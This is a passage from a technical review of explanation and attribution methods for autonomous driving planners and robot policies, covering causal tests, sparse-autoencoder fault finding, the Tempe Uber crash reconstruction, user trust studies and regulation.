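Some evidence suggests that training can make a model's written reasoning influence its trajectory. Changing the meaning of the reasoning affected Alpamayo-1.5 more than Alpamayo-R1 in the KAIST study, and three to five times as much in CARLA. Manalu and colleagues write that the two versions differ only in the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the only cause. *CausalDriveBench* suggests that rewarding Alpamayo for matching its reasons to its trajectories may have damaged its ability to answer causal questions, but the evidence is a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways.

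### Checking a sentence with an attribution

A sentence can express a rule ("the cyclist has right of way"), an intention ("to prepare for the exit") or an absence ("no one is in the next lane"), which a heat map can't. But an attribution can show how much each input mattered, including inputs that a model would rarely write about. For example, none of the reasons quoted here mentions the car's own past motion, though many planners rely on it heavily.

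A written reason is therefore a useful hypothesis, since it tells an engineer which input to change. If the sentence is "stop because the light is red", the engineer can turn the light green in the image. To find out how much of the effect passes through the text, the engineer also has to combine old and new images with old and new text. Suppose the planned distances are as follows:

| | Text: "the light is red" | Text: "the light is green" |
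|---|---|---|
| Red light in the image | 16 m | 18 m |
| Green light in the image | 26 m | 32 m |

Changing both the image and the text adds 16 metres. Changing only the text adds 2 metres with the old image and 6 with the new one, so the text's Shapley value is the average of the two, 4 metres, and the image's is the remaining 12. In this invented case the light does cause the stop, but only a quarter of its effect passes through the sentence.

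The KAIST study tested new text with old images, and new images with the text the model then wrote, but it did not test new images with the old text. This test would take one more run per scene and seed. Its result would need cautious interpretation, because a sentence that contradicts the images is an unusual input for these models.

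## What have these explanations been used for, and did they help?

Engineers have had more use from explanations than anyone else, because they can follow one up with an experiment.

### Faults in driving planners

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked for faults in two end-to-end planners, iPad and GTRS, which score many candidate trajectories and pick the best. A single neuron in such a network often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the planner's internal activations x as a combination of features z, with only a few features active at once:

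$$x\approx Dz,\qquad \text{at most } k \text{ entries of } z \text{ are nonzero}$$

To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers looked at the scenes that activate it most and traced its contribution back to the camera pixels.

Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient between the iPad planner's output and the rear camera. When they removed that camera's images, the features stayed the same. Both tests indicate that the planner ignores what is behind the car. They suspect that other planners trained on the same dataset, NAVSIM, may do so too.

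In GTRS, a feature that responds to a car close ahead also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at lights, so the planner seems to have learned to treat a queue as a sign of a traffic light. Replacing the feature's value with its average changed the score, which confirms that the score depends on the feature. But the label "car ahead" comes from looking at example images. Painting the car out of a red-light scene and checking the traffic-light score would be a more direct test. The shortcut probably did little harm here, since the chosen trajectories scored 99.9% for obeying lights.

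Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features, one of which seemed to lower several scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the planner without the autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but the progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. They don't say what the three features represent, or what happens when three others are switched off. The gain could come from removing a specific fault, or from making an overly aggressive planner more cautious.

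### Faults in robot arms

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, found that attention maps for OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, highlighted the background more than the objects the robot had to handle. Moving a patch of light in the scene cut the model's performance by 36%, which suggests that the model did rely on the background, as the maps indicated. Moving a drawer handle cut performance by 32%, but this is weaker evidence because a robot needs to know where the handle is to open the drawer.

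Their remedy uses a perturbation while the robot is working. At each step, the software paints the target object out of the image and runs the model again. It then favours actions that the model finds more likely when the object is visible. If o is the real image, ô the edited one and ℓ the instruction, the new probability of action a is

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid o,\ell)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{\pi(a\mid \hat o,\ell)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

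Suppose the model assigns 50% each to "left" and "right", but 80% to "left" without the object. The preference for "left" must then come from the background. With α = 1, the formula raises "right" to 80%.

Over nine simulated tasks, average success rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA and from 63.9% to 69.6% for a stronger model, π₀. A third model, Octo, got worse at closing a drawer, succeeding in 31% of attempts before the change and 21% after it. On a real arm, Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 108% in success over six tasks, though tasks took 24% longer. Some of the underlying numbers are small. For stacking cubes, the success rate doubled from 5% to 10%, which is one more success in 20 attempts.

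*See like a Robot* (2026) includes a control that many such studies lack. Its gradient maps suggested that a robot policy relied on the positions of the target object and the robot itself. Masking those regions lowered the success rate. Masking an equally large area elsewhere left it at 51.5%, and masking the same number of scattered pixels left it at 52.5%, so missing data alone doesn't explain the drop.

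Sometimes it is more useful to trace a robot's failure to its training data than to its sensor data. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways or upright depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, the sideways pull mostly appeared with a white background. The robot therefore often pulled sideways when the background was white, even with another book on top, and the upper book fell. A method that traces failures to individual demonstrations could show which ones to remove, whereas a heat map could at most have highlighted the background. Rebalancing the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

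### When the maps didn't help

Engineers also find serious faults without using attribution. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) used controlled experiments to show that several planners steer straight towards the next point on their route. This corrects a car's drift from the centre of its lane when the point is close, but can cause catastrophic steering errors when the point is far away.

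*Ignition* (2018), an early project with a simulated racing car, found that heat maps for the throttle looked like noise, and concluded that the network had learned nothing useful about the throttle. But this was already clear from the network's output, which was nearly always a middling value, while the driver the network was meant to copy used either full throttle or none.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used an image classifier for dog breeds to test whether a simulated user, itself a neural network, could detect a bug. The simulated user was right more than 95% of the time when it was given the classifier's prediction, but only 50% to 65% of the time when it was given heat maps instead.

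Choosing between controllers by how sensible their maps look can favour the worse one. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that one planner's activation maps were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) reports that robot policies using past observations coped better with changed backgrounds than a policy using only the current image, although their maps made less sense to people.

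Software can use an attribution map even if the map makes no sense to a person. Yang and colleagues used the spread of attribution to flag risky plans, and *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reported an earlier attempt at a similar idea.

### Reconstructing the crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator on board to supervise. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the software's own records:

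| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
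| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software detected the pedestrian in time but never predicted that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and so treated her as stationary. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

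The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added to avoid harsh reactions to false alarms. After that, the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed to respond to that situation with a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, and the car struck her at 39 mph.

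This is a good local explanation, and investigators got it from logs and design documents without any attribution method. That was possible because the software was modular. An end-to-end planner might have left no record of labels or predicted paths.

The logs don't record why the label kept changing. An attribution over the lidar points, such as OccAM produces, might have shown whether the classifier was responding to the bicycle, the woman or the gap between them. Engineers would have wanted to know this, but it would hardly have changed the official account, because the larger fault was that the system discarded the track whenever the label changed.

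At the investigators' request, Uber ran a more informative test, a counterfactual, by running the recorded sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. Uber reported that the newer version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. At 44 mph, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop within its original braking limits, so it would have had enough room.

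However, the new version differed in several ways. It kept the track when the label changed, no longer delayed its braking, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It also had other changes that the NTSB doesn't list. The result shows that the changes together would probably have prevented the crash, but not which of them was needed. Testing the three named changes in every combination would take eight runs, and would also show whether any two of them were redundant. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB presents the result as the company's claim.

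Even a complete explanation of the software, including an attribution for the car's failure to brake, would leave out other factors in the death. The NTSB's final report says that the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It also criticises Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, and for an inadequate safety culture.

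### Passengers

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviews studies in which people wanted explanations for near-crashes and emergencies more than for ordinary driving. In one of these studies, explanations of why the car had not done something else helped understanding the most, which is a point in favour of counterfactuals.

Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study, run in a laboratory and on real roads, in which a windscreen display showed passengers what the car had detected, what it was attending to, or both. Explanations that adapted to the level of risk increased passengers' trust and feeling of safety. Tests on real roads are unusual. According to Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, earlier research on acceptance relied largely on surveys, simulators and staged automation,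 often with too many technology enthusiasts among the participants.

An explanation could also make passengers safer by exposing a mistake. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla misread the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would let a passenger step in. This is plausible, but McAfee's experiment did not test how a passenger would react.

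### A robot that talks about its view

Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, built a small mobile robot that explains itself aloud. One model writes a caption for the camera image, and Grad-CAM produces a heat map. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, turns both into a sentence. Thirty students and staff watched the robot and filled in a survey:

| Statement | Yes | Neutral | No |
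|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations helped me understand its decisions | 73.3% | 20% | 6.7% |
| The information was clear and useful | 76.7% | 16.7% | 6.6% |
| The explanations increased my trust in it | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| I felt more in control when it gave explanations | 70% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

But the sentences had little to do with the robot's decisions. Grad-CAM ran on a separate image classifier, so the heat map didn't show what the navigation software or the captioning model used. The language model didn't receive the planned path and was instructed to end each sentence with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". A robot about to turn left could therefore announce a right turn, and nothing in the system would detect the error.

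Sotomi and colleagues checked 196 of the system's outputs against human labels and found 82% agreement. This measures plausibility, meaning whether the robot's account matched what people expected. Survey respondents said they understood the robot's decisions better, but nobody tested whether they did. Zemni and colleagues' quiz, in which participants had to predict a classifier's output, is a better model for testing understanding.

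### A guide dog that announces its detours

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot that leads blind people around obstacles. A language model receives the detected objects and, in two of three settings, the planned path, and produces a comment of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Twelve people, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten wearing eye masks, each walked with the robot six times.

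| What the language model received | Comment every | Satisfaction with explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 s | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned path | 3 s | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over four camera frames, and planned path | 2 s | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the second and third settings was statistically significant. Trust scores were also higher in the second setting than in the third (3.81 against 3.49), but that difference wasn't significant after correction. Sighted participants found the most frequent comments excessive, while the two visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Two people provide only weak evidence, but they are the intended users.

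The main result is a correlation of 0.949 between participants' satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the robot. Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for trust. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because participants gave both ratings straight after the same walk, and those who enjoyed the walk may have rated everything highly. Participants also never rated the robot without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

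These comments are closer to the robot's decisions than the ones from Sotomi and colleagues' robot, because the planned path does go into the text. But the language model still has to guess that the chair is the reason for the turn. Deleting the chair from the robot's map and planning again would show whether it was. Young and colleagues did not run this test. They acknowledge that the robot sometimes announced turns that didn't exist, and one participant who noticed a mismatch was less satisfied.

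Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". This is worrying because the system makes mistakes, and a language model's comments can sound just as definite when they are wrong. A simple experiment would give some participants comments from a different walk. If their trust rose just as much, the explanations would be increasing trust without giving people a better reason for it.

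### What regulators have asked for

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues write that regulators and consumers expect the decisions of automated vehicles to be explainable. This general expectation is much weaker than a duty to explain why a car braked at a particular moment.

When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and companies could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require these assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing and include a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

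The six recommendations concern whether a company manages risk well in general. None calls for an explanation of a single action or for a particular kind of data recording. They date from 2019 and were not binding, so they don't establish what the law requires today.

The industry standard ISO 26262 is similar in this respect. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, it covers the development of a vehicle's software and hardware and sorts hazards into four classes, A to D.

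Atakishiyev and colleagues want cars to keep a history of their actions paired with explanations, for use when a crash has no witnesses. The Tempe investigation suggests that recording detections, labels, predicted paths and plans is more important, along with enough sensor data to rerun the software. Investigators can derive explanations from these records and test them. If the log contains only a driving VLA's written reasons, investigators would have to trust those reasons without being able to check them.

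### How much time is there?

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanations by how soon they are needed. A warning about a sudden obstacle has to arrive within milliseconds, and an explanation of what the car has detected within seconds. Reasons for a change of route can take minutes, and an analysis after the trip can take days or years. They also cite an experiment in which drivers given four seconds' notice to take back control did so faster but less well than with seven seconds' notice.

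The reported run times come from different computers, so the comparison is rough:

| Explanation | Time | Does it run the controller or detector again? |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp's heat map | 2 ms | No |
| WHY's sentence from the robot's own votes | 2.5 ms | No |
| Ye and colleagues' estimate of each rule's pressure | 8 ms | No |
| Halilović and Krivić's imitation of LIME | 0.25 s | No |
| Sotomi and colleagues' spoken sentence | 6 to 51 s | No |
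| OccAM's lidar map | about 50 s | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues' six-camera map | 3 to 21 min | Yes |
| Bassan and colleagues' smallest guaranteed explanation | 4.5 min on average | No, it uses a proof |

Sotomi and colleagues' robot took about 20 seconds on average to produce an explanation, while a whole run took about 23. The delay was partly due to the robot's small onboard computer, and they expect better hardware to reduce it to under five seconds. That would still be too slow for an emergency like the one in Tempe, which the car's software detected 1.2 seconds before impact.

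None of the methods in the table that take less than a second run the controller on altered inputs. WHY doesn't need to, because it uses the votes that decide the action, but the other three can miss part of what the controller does. For now, attributions that test many pixels or lidar points, formal proofs, and edits to whole camera sequences are only practical after the drive.

Deleting objects from a list is the most likely exception. The robot planner that Halilović and Krivić explained produces a new path every 200 milliseconds, so deleting ten obstacles one at a time to test each should take about two seconds on a spare processor. That is too slow for a warning, but fast enough to tell a bystander which obstacle the robot is avoiding.
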